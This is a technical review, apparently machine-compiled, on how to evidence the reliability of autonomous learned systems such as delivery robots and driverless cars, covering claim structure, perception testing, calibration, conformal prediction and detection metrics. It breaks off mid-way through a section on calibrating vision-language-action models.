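# Evidence of reliability for autonomous learned systems, from perception to runtime adaptation

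## What a reliability claim says at each level

An autonomous learned system is a machine or program that takes in data about its surroundings and acts on it without step-by-step human direction, using rules learned from examples. Driverless cars, delivery robots and software agents that operate a computer are all such systems. The reliability of such a system is its ability to do what its users require, without failure, for a stated time and under stated conditions. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, takes this definition from the standards for dependable engineering and argues that it keeps its meaning for language models, although reliability becomes much harder to measure.

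Reliability differs from capability. A robot that folds a shirt in a demonstration has a capability, and its reliability is how many of the next thousand shirts it will fold. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) applies this distinction to policies, the learned rules that turn what a robot perceives into actions. A policy capable of dexterous work can still fail in use, because real surroundings vary without limit and errors compound. Reliability also differs from safety, which means freedom from intolerable harm. A robot that keeps stopping for no reason is unreliable but hardly dangerous. The same statistics apply to both, so *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) treats a probabilistic safety claim as a reliability claim about the failures that affect safety.

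### Four levels in one delivery trip

In this invented example, a fleet of identical robots carries parcels through a large office building. A trip lasts 10 minutes. The camera takes 10 frames a second and the software makes one decision a second, so a trip has 6,000 frames and 600 decisions. The fleet makes 200 trips a day. The building's owner will accept a collision on at most 1 trip in 1,000, or an average of one every five days, and wants the manufacturer to show with 95% confidence that the fleet meets this limit. The manufacturer can update the learned model every night.

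Suppose a person steps out of a lift four metres ahead of the robot. During perception, a neural network turns the camera frame into a list of objects with positions, in this case a person four metres away, with 90% certainty. During action selection, the policy uses the list and the planned route to pick one of its options, in this case slowing down. Slowing down changes what the camera records next, and several hundred further decisions follow before the parcel arrives or the robot hits something. The complete run is called an episode. That night the manufacturer retrains the model on the day's recordings, and tomorrow the robot may brake earlier or later for the same person. Runtime adaptation is any such change to the model, its memory or its thresholds that is based on data gathered in use.

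An error at one level need not cause a failure at the next. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) defines an error as the difference between a learned component's output and the correct output, and counts it as a failure only if it meets a further condition, such as exceeding a set bound. In the paper's example, an unmanned aircraft taxis using a camera, and a network estimates from each image how far the nose wheel is from the runway centreline. The quantity of interest for the network is the distribution of its estimation error, while for the aircraft it is the probability that the true distance from the centreline stays within the permitted offset. The aircraft can stay well within that offset even when the estimates are slightly wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) makes the related point that, for driverless cars,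 uncertainty in perception is relevant to a decision only if resolving it would change the plan. Similarly, if a robot's route turns off before a lift, whether the shape by the lift is a person or a coat stand makes no difference to the robot's plan.

### Systems that merge perception and action

All this assumes a pipeline, in which separate components handle perception, planning and control, each passing its output to the next. An end-to-end system instead has a single learned component that maps sensor data directly to control commands. The most prominent recent examples are vision-language-action models, large models that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys 89 works on them. Developers typically start with a model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further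 on recordings of robots until it outputs actions.

Kadam and Parsa distinguish three architectures. In a monolithic model, one network does everything. A dual-system model couples a slow vision-language network to a fast action module. The two train together and communicate through numbers with no human-readable meaning. A hierarchical model produces a readable intermediate step, such as a subtask in words or a path drawn on the image, which a separately trained policy carries out.

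A model's architecture determines which claims a tester can check. With a hierarchical model, the tester can compare the intermediate step with the truth, and can also give the lower policy a correct intermediate step and observe what it does. A monolithic model may not output a list of objects to compare with the truth. If it drives the robot towards the person by the lift, the tester cannot tell from the movement alone whether the model failed to detect the person or detected them and selected the wrong action. The smallest claim an outside observer can check then covers everything from image to action, so the first two levels become one. Some monolithic models, including the household robot model π0.5, output a subtask in text before they act. The tester can read that text, but would need further evidence to show that the action depended on it.

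These models also make it unclear what counts as one decision, because many of them output a chunk of several future actions at once. According to Kadam and Parsa, the navigation model OmniVLA produces chunks of eight actions three times a second, while NaVILA, which steers legged robots, handles about one frame a second. Anyone who reports failures per decision has to state whether a chunk of eight actions counts as one decision or eight.

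### The six parts of a claim

A reliability claim has six parts: the failure, the unit, the operating conditions, the tolerated rate, the confidence, and the events that void it. Zhao gives an example with all six for a customer-support chatbot. The operator accepts a given version only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a failure of severity 3 or worse in one conversation about a disputed bill is below 2.5% (a hypothetical threshold). The decision applies to a stated group of customers for a stated period, within stated limits on change.

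It is hard to define exactly what counts as a failure, such as whether a robot has collided with someone if it only brushes against their coat. Someone or something must also detect the failure. Zhao calls the procedure that decides whether a failure occurred the oracle, and distinguishes it from the failure itself because the procedure can be wrong. For example, if the robot's bumper switch responds only to a firm push, the log will omit lighter collisions.

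The unit of evidence is whatever counts as one trial. The same collision rate can be expressed as one in 1,000 trips, one in 6 million frames, or one in about 167 hours of driving, but each figure requires a different test. The claim must also define the unit's boundaries, such as whether a trip counts if staff pick up a stuck robot halfway.

Operating conditions are the places, traffic and tasks for which the claim holds. A list of them is not enough, since the failure rate also depends on how often each one comes up. Reliability engineers call this distribution the operational profile. In the simplest case, where the system either always or never fails on a given input x,

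probability of failure = Σ p(x) · F(x),

where p(x) is the probability that x comes up in use and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. The profile can move the result a long way. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, scored 90.9% on one set of reading tasks and 55.2% on another. Users who send four tasks of the first kind for every one of the second would get about 84% right answers, and users with the opposite habit about 62%, from the same model.

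Small departures from the tested conditions can matter even more. Kadam and Parsa report on LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of a standard simulation benchmark for robot arms. Two well-known vision-language-action models that scored above 90% on the original benchmark fell to 0% when the testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions. The original scores were correct only for objects in their usual places.

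The tolerated rate has to be a rate of failures, not a count of defects. Zhao recalls a study by Adams of nine IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure on average once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

Rate and confidence belong together. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write guarantees for learned systems in the form

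P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

with ε for the tolerated error and δ for the risk that the guarantee is mistaken. For collisions of the delivery robot, ε is 0.001 per trip and δ is 0.05.

Finally, every claim lapses at some point. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Strigini (2025) notes that any inference from accident-free driving assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it has changed. Zhao adds that the measuring procedure must also stay the same, because a new oracle can shift the measured reliability of an unchanged system. The claim about the robot would be void if it got a new camera (a change to the system), if the lobby were refurbished (a change in the conditions of use), or if the bumper switch were made more sensitive (a change in measurement).

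### Chance, ignorance and the strength of evidence

Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe two kinds of uncertainty that affect these numbers. Aleatoric uncertainty is natural variability, such as noise in a range sensor or a gust of wind. Epistemic uncertainty is incomplete knowledge, such as a friction coefficient that engineers know only roughly. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but only helps engineers describe aleatoric uncertainty. Weather can be a source of both, because it varies and because the system may not have been tested in some conditions.

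Bensalem and colleagues make the distinction exact for a classifier by splitting its error rate into three terms:

error = estimation error + approximation error + Bayes error.

Estimation error is the distance between the trained network and the best network of the same design. Approximation error is the distance between that best network and the best possible classifier of any design. Both are epistemic. The Bayes error is what even the best possible classifier would get wrong, because the same input sometimes goes with different correct answers. It is aleatoric, and it is irreducible only while the kind of input data stays fixed. For example, a reflection in a glass door may look exactly like a person to a camera, and no amount of training on camera images will help, but a second sensor may tell the two apart.

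Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. If the robot's detector assigns 90% confidence to each of a thousand detections, about 900 of them should be right. A calibrated detector can still be useless. If 3% of frames contain a person, a detector that outputs 3% for every frame is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the frames with a person from those without. A detector can also be calibrated on average but overconfident in the bright lobby and underconfident in the corridors.

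The detector's 90% describes a single detection, whereas the 95% in the owner's demand describes the evidence, as the confidence level of an upper bound on the collision rate. A 95% upper confidence bound is calculated from test results by a method that, over many repeats of the whole test, would give a figure at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. If the fleet completes one day of 200 trips without a collision, the observed rate is zero, but the bound is about 1.5%, because robots that collided on 1.5% of their trips would still complete 200 independent trips without a collision about one day in twenty. One day without a collision is therefore compatible with a collision rate fifteen times the permitted one.

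That calculation assumes the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the probabilities for another. Consecutive frames are far from independent. If the detector fails on a dark coat in poor light, it will probably fail again a tenth of a second later, so 6,000 frames from one trip contain far less information than one frame from each of 6,000 trips. Separate trips are less dependent, but those on the same day still share the same crowds and wet floor. Zhao warns that a tester who ignores such dependence will report intervals that are too narrow.

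Exchangeability is a weaker assumption. It means that shuffling the trials, old and new together, would not change their joint distribution. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable but not independent, because an ace on the first draw makes an ace on the second less likely. Conformal prediction, a method that puts error margins around a model's outputs, relies on exchangeability. A learned system can break this assumption by its own behaviour. If staff recorded the test images while pushing the robot down the middle of the corridor, but the robot drives close to the wall when it steers itself, the old images do not represent what its camera now records. This is called closed-loop distribution shift, and it can arise without any change in the building.

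### One claim for each level

The delivery robot's manufacturer could use these terms to make four claims. The rates are invented, and each claim has 95% confidence. The operating conditions are the building's public floors during office hours, with their usual traffic.

- Perception: of the frames in which a person stands within three metres ahead, the detector misses the person in at most 1 in 200. A change of camera, lighting or detector voids the claim.
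- Action selection: given a correct list of obstacles, at most 1 decision in 10,000 commands a speed at which the robot cannot stop in time. A change of policy, brakes or maximum load voids it.
- Whole episodes: at most 1 trip in 1,000 ends in a collision. A change to any part of the robot, to the building or to the pattern of deliveries voids it.
- Runtime adaptation: at most 1 nightly update in 100 puts into service a model that collides on more than 1 trip in 1,000. A change to the retraining procedure, its data sources or the release test voids it.

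The action claim includes the condition "given a correct list of obstacles" so that a missed person does not count against the policy. A monolithic model takes no such list, so its manufacturer would have to merge the first two claims.

The adaptation claim is unusual because nobody can observe its failure directly. Testers can observe a collision, but they have to infer from evidence about episodes that a model's collision rate is too high. For the episode claim, the problem is the number of trips. If the model changes every night, each version makes only 200 trips, and 200 clean trips can't support a bound lower than 1.5%. Unless evidence from one version can count towards the next, the fleet will never make enough trips to support the owner's figure.

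The supply of evidence thus shrinks steeply from the first level to the last:

| Level | Unit, with number per day across the fleet | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | One camera frame (1.2 million) | The detector misses a person ahead |
| Action selection | One decision (120,000) | The robot keeps its speed towards a known obstacle |
| Whole episodes | One trip (200) | The trip ends in a collision |
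| Runtime adaptation | One update (at most 1) | The new model collides more often than permitted |

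## Testing perception and its stated uncertainty

Perception provides more trials than any other level, but most camera frames in the delivery example show an empty corridor, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Before counting errors, a tester has to decide which errors matter and what counts as one trial.

### Failures sorted by consequence

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty about the list of objects that the planner receives: whether an object exists, its state (such as position and speed), and its class.

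Missed objects are usually the most dangerous errors, because a planner cannot avoid an object that perception has not reported. False objects, or phantoms, make the robot brake unnecessarily. In a corridor this only causes a delay, but on a motorway the car behind may not stop in time. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, therefore score misses and phantoms on different scales. For a missed object, they compute the hardest braking the vehicle would need at any moment while the object goes undetected. For a phantom, they compute the total speed the vehicle would lose by braking for it over the phantom's lifetime.

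The direction of a position error matters. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a truck ahead and two predicted boxes, one slightly too near and one slightly too far. The two boxes score equally on standard measures of overlap and distance, but only the one that is too far leaves the near side of the truck uncovered, so a planner that relies on it may drive into the truck.

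Misclassifying an object matters mainly because the software uses the class to predict how the object will move. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger et al., 2020) quotes the US National Transportation Safety Board on a fatal crash in 2018, in which the car's software classified a pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. Its prediction of the pedestrian's path varied with the classification.

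A detector can also make any of these errors with high confidence when the input is unfamiliar. A mirrored wall or a person carrying a mattress may resemble nothing in the training images, and the detector may still output "empty corridor" with 99% confidence. A planner designed to slow down for uncertain detections will then not slow down. If the test images also lack such scenes, the test cannot measure how often this happens, which is one reason developers add alarms for unfamiliar inputs.

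The tester's matching rule determines whether an object counts as misplaced or missed. Kaul and colleagues pair a detection with a labelled object only if their centres are within 2 metres of each other. A detection that is 2.1 metres off therefore counts as a miss, although a real planner might handle the error. The same rule would be too lenient in an office corridor, where it would accept a detection that places a person against the wrong wall.

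### Why the length of a miss matters

The robot manufacturer's perception claim allows the detector to miss a person within three metres in 1 frame in 200. Suppose a test contains 4,000 frames with a person in that range and the detector misses the person in 20 of them. That meets the claim however the misses are distributed, but their distribution affects safety. The robot drives at 1.5 metres a second, or 15 centimetres per frame. If the 20 misses are scattered, each one delays braking by 15 centimetres of travel, and software that tracks objects from frame to frame can often fill in the missing detection. If the 20 misses are consecutive, the robot covers three metres and hits the person.

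The braking that the robot needs also grows faster than the distance shrinks. For a stationary obstacle, the formula that Kaul and colleagues use reduces to

a = v² / (2(d − v·t)),

where v is the speed, d the distance and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. A robot that detects the person at three metres needs to brake at 0.44 m/s². After 10 missed frames it needs 1.07 m/s², and after 16 missed frames 7.5 m/s², three quarters of the limit that Kaul and colleagues assume for a car in an emergency.

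If misses were independent, a run of three would start about once every 8 million frames. In practice, misses come in runs because their causes, such as a dark coat in poor light, persist. Kaul and colleagues tested detectors on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore, and found that one detector missed a car directly ahead for 38 consecutive labelled frames, or about 19 seconds. Phantoms, which are detections of objects that aren't there, also persist. One system produced 36,239 phantom cars and another 40,172, but the first would have caused more needless braking because its phantoms lasted longer. Its total speed loss would have been 60,242 m/s, compared with 39,955 m/s for the second.

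Their scores for missed objects need more caution. The filter that selects possible collisions ignores lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars with a critical score were not in the vehicle's path. The median sideways distance was over 20 metres. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find cases to inspect, but advise against using them for certification.

Testing the delivery robot works better per encounter than per frame. An encounter lasts from when a person enters the three-metre zone ahead of the robot until they leave it. In each encounter, the tester records the longest run of frames in which the robot misses the person, and counts the encounter as a failure if that run exceeds a limit. Five frames would be a reasonable limit, since the robot can still stop after five misses by braking at about 0.6 m/s².

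### Collecting the evidence

The test starts with a sample of the operating conditions. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) identify the relevant conditions for a self-parking car by taking a hazard, such as a collision with a hidden pedestrian, tracing the events that lead to it, and listing the conditions each event depends on. They then divide each condition into measurable ranges. Fog has five, from visibility above 1,610 metres to visibility below 60 metres. Rain has three, and counts as heavy above 0.77 centimetres an hour. The ranges for fog, rain, snow, speed, ambient light and vehicle lighting give 1,350 combinations, and although some of these cannot occur, no tester could sample the rest evenly.

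A practical compromise is to sample encounters at random from normal operation and add more from rare or difficult conditions. The tester must then weight the results to match the operational profile. For example, the lobby might account for 20% of encounters in use but half of those in the test. If the detector fails in 4% of lobby encounters and 1% of corridor encounters, the raw failure rate is 2.5%, but the rate in use is 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.6%.

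Hoss and colleagues describe two common ways to get true labels for road tests: people draw boxes around objects in dense laser scans, or high-precision satellite receivers on the other vehicles record their positions. Satellite positioning works poorly indoors, so the robot's manufacturer would need human labellers or fixed sensors in the building. The labels must not depend on the detector, because labellers who merely correct its boxes will tend to overlook the people it missed. Hoss and colleagues also report requirements from an industry white paper, including that the test recordings be separate from those used in development and that the labels be accurate enough for the purpose of the test. For example, if labellers miss 1 person in 100, their labels cannot support a claim that the detector misses only 1 in 200.

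For each subgroup, the tester then computes the share of encounters with a long miss, the number of phantoms per hour, and the signed distance and speed errors. Useful subgroups for the robot include lobby and corridor, daylight and artificial light, and people who are walking, crouching or using a wheelchair. Each result needs its own confidence bound. If 300 independent lobby encounters contain no long miss, the 95% upper bound on the long-miss rate in the lobby is about 1%, no matter how many clean corridor encounters the tester has.

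Every rate also depends on the confidence at which the software accepts a detection. Kaul and colleagues accepted every detection above 0.1, a threshold that balances misses and phantoms differently for each detector. On nuScenes, a system that combines camera and laser data produced 3,440 phantom cars, about a tenth as many as the two laser-only systems, but it missed 3,865 real cars, while they missed 3,252 and 3,554. A miss rate reported without the phantom rate and the threshold is therefore incomplete.

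### Expected calibration error

The last step is to test the stated uncertainty. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual summary. The tester sorts n detections into bins by stated confidence, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. For each bin b, the tester compares the average stated confidence with the share of detections that were right, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of detections n_b:

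ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |share right in b − average confidence in b|.

Suppose the robot's detector outputs 1,000 detections, all with 90% confidence:

| Place | Detections | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors | 800 | 736 | 92% | 2 points |
| Lobby | 200 | 164 | 82% | 8 points |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 0 points |

The overall expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but in the lobby 18% of detections are wrong when the detector's stated confidence implies 10%. In the corridors, fewer detections are wrong than the stated confidence implies, and the two differences cancel when detections from both places are averaged within a confidence bin.

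The tester must also check whether the lobby gap could be chance. If the 200 lobby detections are independent and the true share is 90%, the standard deviation of the observed share is about 2 points, so a gap of 8 points is almost certainly real. If the detections are runs of 10 frames from only 20 encounters, the standard deviation could be nearly 7 points, and the same gap could easily be chance. Small samples also inflate ECE. A perfectly calibrated detector with 100 independent detections at 90% confidence has an average ECE of about 2.4 points.

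ECE computed in this way also excludes any object the detector missed, such as a person, because only detected objects have a confidence value to check.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction uses past errors to set a margin, with a guarantee on how often that margin will be too small. The developer keeps some labelled cases out of training and uses them only to set the margin, which is why the method is called "split". For example, the manufacturer could use this method with 400 labelled encounters to set a margin for the distance to a person that is too small in at most 5% of cases.

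1. Choose a score that is high when the output is wrong in the dangerous direction. Here the score is the estimated distance minus the true distance, which is positive when the person is closer than the detector's estimate.
2. Compute the score for one randomly chosen frame from each of the 400 encounters. Using one frame per encounter prevents long encounters from dominating the sample.
3. Sort the scores and find the position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of scores and α the permitted error rate. This gives 401 × 0.95 = 380.95, so k is 381.
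4. Take the 381st smallest score as the margin. Suppose it is 0.42 metres.
5. In operation, subtract the margin from every estimate. If the detector places a person at 4 metres, the planner uses 3.58 metres.

The guarantee holds if the new case and the 400 calibration cases are exchangeable. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 401 ranks (ignoring ties), so the probability that it is no larger than the 381st smallest calibration score is 381/401, or 95.01%. The 380th, which is the plain 95th percentile of the 400, would give only 380/401, or 94.76%. The guarantee does not depend on the detector's quality, because a poor detector gets a wide margin.

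The 95% is an average in two ways, the first of which is over possible calibration sets. The manufacturer has only one set, and an unlucky one gives a margin that is too small. With 400 independent cases, the true error rate exceeds 5% for about 47% of calibration sets, and it lies between roughly 3.3% and 6.9% for 90% of them. A manufacturer who wants 95% confidence that this particular margin fails in at most 5% of cases must use a higher score, which a binomial calculation puts at the 388th smallest.

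The guarantee also holds only on average over cases. If 80% of encounters happen in corridors and 20% in the lobby, the margin could fail in 2.5% of corridor cases and 15% of lobby cases and still fail in 5% overall. An owner therefore can't tell from the overall rate whether the robot is reliable in the lobby.

The remedy is to calibrate each subgroup separately, which requires much more data. With 80 lobby cases, the manufacturer would take the 77th smallest score. The standard deviation of the resulting error rate across calibration sets rises from 1.1 percentage points with 400 cases to 2.4 with 80. With fewer than 19 cases, the required position exceeds the number of scores, so no finite margin can provide the guarantee. At 400 cases each, ten subgroups would require 4,000 labelled encounters, and the 1,350 combinations from the parking example would require 540,000. The software must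 also identify the subgroup during operation. The robot can use its map to determine that it is in the lobby, but it cannot apply a special margin to people in dark coats if it fails to recognise the coats.

A distance margin does not protect a person whom the detector missed. To reduce misses, the manufacturer can use the same method to set the acceptance threshold. Each person's score is one minus the highest confidence of any detection that matches them, and the 381st smallest score determines the threshold. This usually produces more phantoms. If the detector outputs no matching box for 20 or more of the 400 people, no threshold reaches 95%.

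All of this fails if new cases differ from the calibration cases. They can differ because the inputs are unfamiliar or because of closed-loop distribution shift. In the second case, a calibrated detector can become unreliable once a planner uses its output, because the planner's actions change the inputs the detector receives.

### The dispute over detection scores

The standard single-number measure for comparing detectors is mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of detections that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the acceptance threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is its mean over object classes.

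Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, objected that mAP ignores context. A detector that always places a phantom directly ahead of the car gets roughly the same mAP as one that places it 30 metres behind. They proposed to score a detector by how much its errors change a planner's output. They trained a neural network on about 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes to predict where a car will be over the next few seconds, as a probability for each cell of a map with 30-centimetre cells. They then ran it twice on each scene, once with the true objects and once with the detector's. Their score, the planning KL-divergence (PKL), is

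PKL = Σ D(P_true ‖ P_detected),

summed over the future time steps. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical.

To test PKL, Philion and colleagues added artificial errors to 75 scenes and asked online workers which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. Of 730 answers, 79% agreed with PKL and 21% with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in position, size, orientation, speed and other attributes. They chose scenes on which the two scores disagreed, so the 79% does not apply to ordinary scenes. They note that some workers may have misunderstood the task. The study measured human judgements of danger, and no car drove with any of the detectors.

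Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested how detectors affect driving in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained eight designs of laser-based detector and saved each one after 36 and 72 hours of training, which gave 16 detectors. They tested each on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic, with the same tracking, planning and control software. They correlated the detectors' offline scores with their collisions and with their driving scores, which combine route completion with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The planner-centred offline scores were the average and final distances between the path planned from true objects and the path planned from detected ones.

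| Detection score in the study by Schreier and colleagues | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average distance between planned paths | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average precision weighted by heading accuracy | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Final distance between planned paths | 0.703 | 0.653 |

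The standard scores predicted driving performance better than the planner-centred ones, most clearly for collisions. Schreier and colleagues advise against relying on planner-centred scores alone. They found that weighting average precision towards nearby objects raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. The second correlation fell because the weighting favours cautious cars, which complete less of the route.

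The study did not test PKL, so it does not refute it. Path distance is a cruder measure, since a shift of one metre counts the same on an empty road as beside a pedestrian. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight complete driving methods and found no significant correlation between distance-based errors on recorded data and driving quality in simulation (−0.36), while a score that includes safety and progress had a correlation of 0.90. This supports the point about path distance only indirectly, because the methods were planners rather than detectors.

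The 2023 study has other limitations. All the detectors fed a single planner, and Schreier and colleagues warn that a different planner might depend on other cues. The study also tested only sixteen detectors. Even if they were independent, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.85 would run from about 0.62 to 0.95, which includes every value in the driving-score column. Finally, the detection scores came from recordings of the detectors' own simulated drives. Developers normally compute these scores on a fixed dataset that another vehicle recorded, where the correlation could be weaker.

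The standard scores remain a sensible default for comparing detectors quickly. They took about four minutes to compute, while one detector's simulated drives took three days. PKL may still help find the dangerous errors within a scene, which is the question the human study addressed.

### Safety-weighted scores and their validation

Several other scores still compare detections with labelled objects but give more weight to dangerous errors, without running a planner. Volk and colleagues combine detection quality with detection delay and the likely injury from hitting a missed object. In one of their scenes, a detector finds five of nine objects and produces no phantoms, so its precision is 100% and its recall 56%. Its safety score is zero because one of the missed objects is a cyclist on a collision course. They compared their score only with standard scores, and its verbal grades, such as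 "low probability of minor injuries", come from the score's design rather than from collision data. *EPSM* (2025) adds lane detection, since an error about the lane can change which objects are critical. It states that such an offline score cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

Liao and colleagues offer stronger validation. Their score builds on *USC* (2022), short for "uncompromising spatial constraints", which checks whether the predicted box fully covers the real object from the vehicle's viewpoint and is no farther away than the object. Averaging USC with NDS gives NDS-USC. In earlier closed-loop simulations, which they ran themselves, NDS-USC had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.806 for NDS and 0.699 for mAP. In the study by Schreier and colleagues, NDS and average precision both correlated with collisions at about 0.90, so these figures evidently depend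 on the detectors, planner and simulator. A tester cannot assume that any of them will hold for a delivery robot.

Liao and colleagues also used the idea in training. They trained SparseDrive, a model that learns perception and planning together, with an added term that favours coverage of an object's near side. Its collision rate on nuScenes, averaged over ten training runs, fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, even though its NDS, a standard detection score, fell slightly from 52.4% to 51.5%. However, nuScenes consists of recordings, so the planned paths could not influence what happened next.

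A high correlation helps a developer choose between detectors but does not provide a collision rate. Liao and colleagues tried to derive one from a correlation for a road junction where roadside sensors assist driverless cars. They assumed a correlation of −0.8 and a linear relation, and estimated that the sensors would cut collisions from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. Under the same model, a junction with 1.44 collisions a year would have none. They acknowledge that the assumptions are strong. The weakest concerns the slope of the line, which depends on how much collision counts vary between perception systems. They instead used the chance variation expected from year to year at one junction, so the simulation results do not support the estimate.

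## Testing the choice of actions

A tester scores a detector by comparing its output with the truth, such as whether a person was four metres ahead. But there is rarely just one correct action. When the delivery robot meets a person in a corridor, it can pass on the left, pass on the right or wait, and all three may be acceptable.

### What counts as a wrong action

The tester often cannot know which action was best. The log records what happened after the robot passed on the left, but not what would have happened if it had waited. Whether an action does harm also depends on what follows. For example, driving towards the person at full speed does no harm if the robot brakes two decisions later.

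A tester can check an action against a rule, ask people to label every acceptable option, or let the run continue and record how it ends. A rule is quick to apply but covers only the cases its author thought of. Labelling takes time, and labellers may disagree. The building's owner cares about the outcome of the run, but hundreds of decisions contribute to it, so a tester cannot tell from a failed run which decision was wrong.

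The manufacturer's action claim is that at most 1 decision in 10,000 commands a speed at which the robot cannot stop in time. At speed v, with reaction time t and deceleration a, the robot needs a distance of v·t + v²/(2a) to stop. At 1.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1 m/s², that is about 1.6 metres. Commanding 1.5 m/s with an obstacle 1.2 metres ahead is therefore a failure, even if no collision follows.

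Since this claim assumes a correct list of obstacles, the tester can feed lists directly to the policy without driving the robot. About 30,000 independent decisions without a failure would support the claim with 95% confidence. Replaying lists is much faster than taking one decision from each real trip, which would require 150 days of operation. The lists must still match the operational profile, and lists logged under an older policy can be unrepresentative because of closed-loop distribution shift.

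### Failures to count separately

A confident wrong action is a bad action to which the policy assigns a high probability. Safeguards triggered by uncertainty will miss it, just as they miss a confident detection error.

A policy can also ignore uncertainty that the system has reported. Suppose the detector outputs 55% for a coat stand and 45% for a person, and the policy plans as if the object were certainly a coat stand. The tester can replay the scene with different confidences and check whether the robot slows down as the probability of a person rises.

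Tests should separately count harmful actions that cannot be undone, because an average error rate does not distinguish them from mistakes the robot can correct. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. If the robot picks up the metal bowl, it can still put it back, but switching on the microwave with that bowl inside may start a fire.

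Finally, a robot can stop or ask for help needlessly, which can also make it fail its task. At a simulated crossroads in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, a car that treated every unrecognised object as an obstacle failed every time because its planner could not find a way past. A robot that asks about everything will make few confident errors, so a tester should always report the rate of requests alongside the rate of errors.

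### Why a policy's probability is not its chance of success

Most vision-language-action models learn by imitation. Training raises the probability of the actions that human demonstrators took, so an action's probability estimates how often demonstrators would take it in a similar situation. If half of them passed people on the left and half on the right, a well-trained policy gives each option 50%, even if both succeed almost every time. After a robot arm has dropped a glass, the policy may give its next movement a probability near 100%, although the task can no longer succeed.

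The way these models encode actions widens the gap. OpenVLA, an open-source model that several of the studies below use, describes each movement with seven numbers: six for the motion of the gripper in space and one for opening or closing it. It chooses each number from 256 bins and gives every bin a probability. A common confidence score is the average of the seven highest probabilities:

c = (1/7) · Σ max p_d,

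where p_d is the distribution over the bins for dimension d. If all seven maxima are 0.9, c is 0.9, but the probability of that exact combination is only 0.9⁷, or 0.48, if the seven choices are independent. Neither number is the probability that the robot will finish the task. Two neighbouring bins may also stand for almost the same movement, so a policy that splits its probability between them looks doubtful when it is not.

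The score can still help predict success, because a policy usually gives high probabilities in familiar situations and usually performs better in them. Experiments have to determine whether this link is strong enough to be useful.

### Calibration of vision-language-action models

In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) tested four models on LIBERO, the simulation benchmark for robot arms from which LIBERO-PRO was derived. They used four sets of 10 tasks and ran each task from 50 starting positions, for 500 trials per set. Including compressed versions of OpenVLA, they tested 22 combinations of model and task set. For each trial, they compared the average action probability before the first movement with whether the trial succeeded.

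Besides expected calibration error (ECE), Zollo and Zemel computed the Brier score, which is the mean of (c − y)², where c is the model's confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The Brier score was generally worse where models failed more often. ECE followed the same pattern for OpenVLA and MolmoAct, but not clearly for UniVLA and NORA. Zollo and Zemel suggest that these two models encode actions in a compressed form, which may weaken the link between the probabilities and success.

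Calibration also depends on when it is measured. In six combinations with OpenVLA, it improved sharply until about halfway through the task, then levelled off or worsened. The late decline fits the example of the dropped glass. To use this result, a robot would need a separate estimate of its progress, because the percentage completed is unknown during a run.

Zollo and Zemel tried two corrections that leave the robot's actions unchanged:

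- **Prompt ensembles.** A language model rewrites the instruction in 20 ways, for example "grab the mug" for "pick up the coffee cup". The policy computes a confidence for each wording, and the average becomes the final score. ECE fell in five of six tests, by up to about 40% for OpenVLA, and rose slightly in the sixth.
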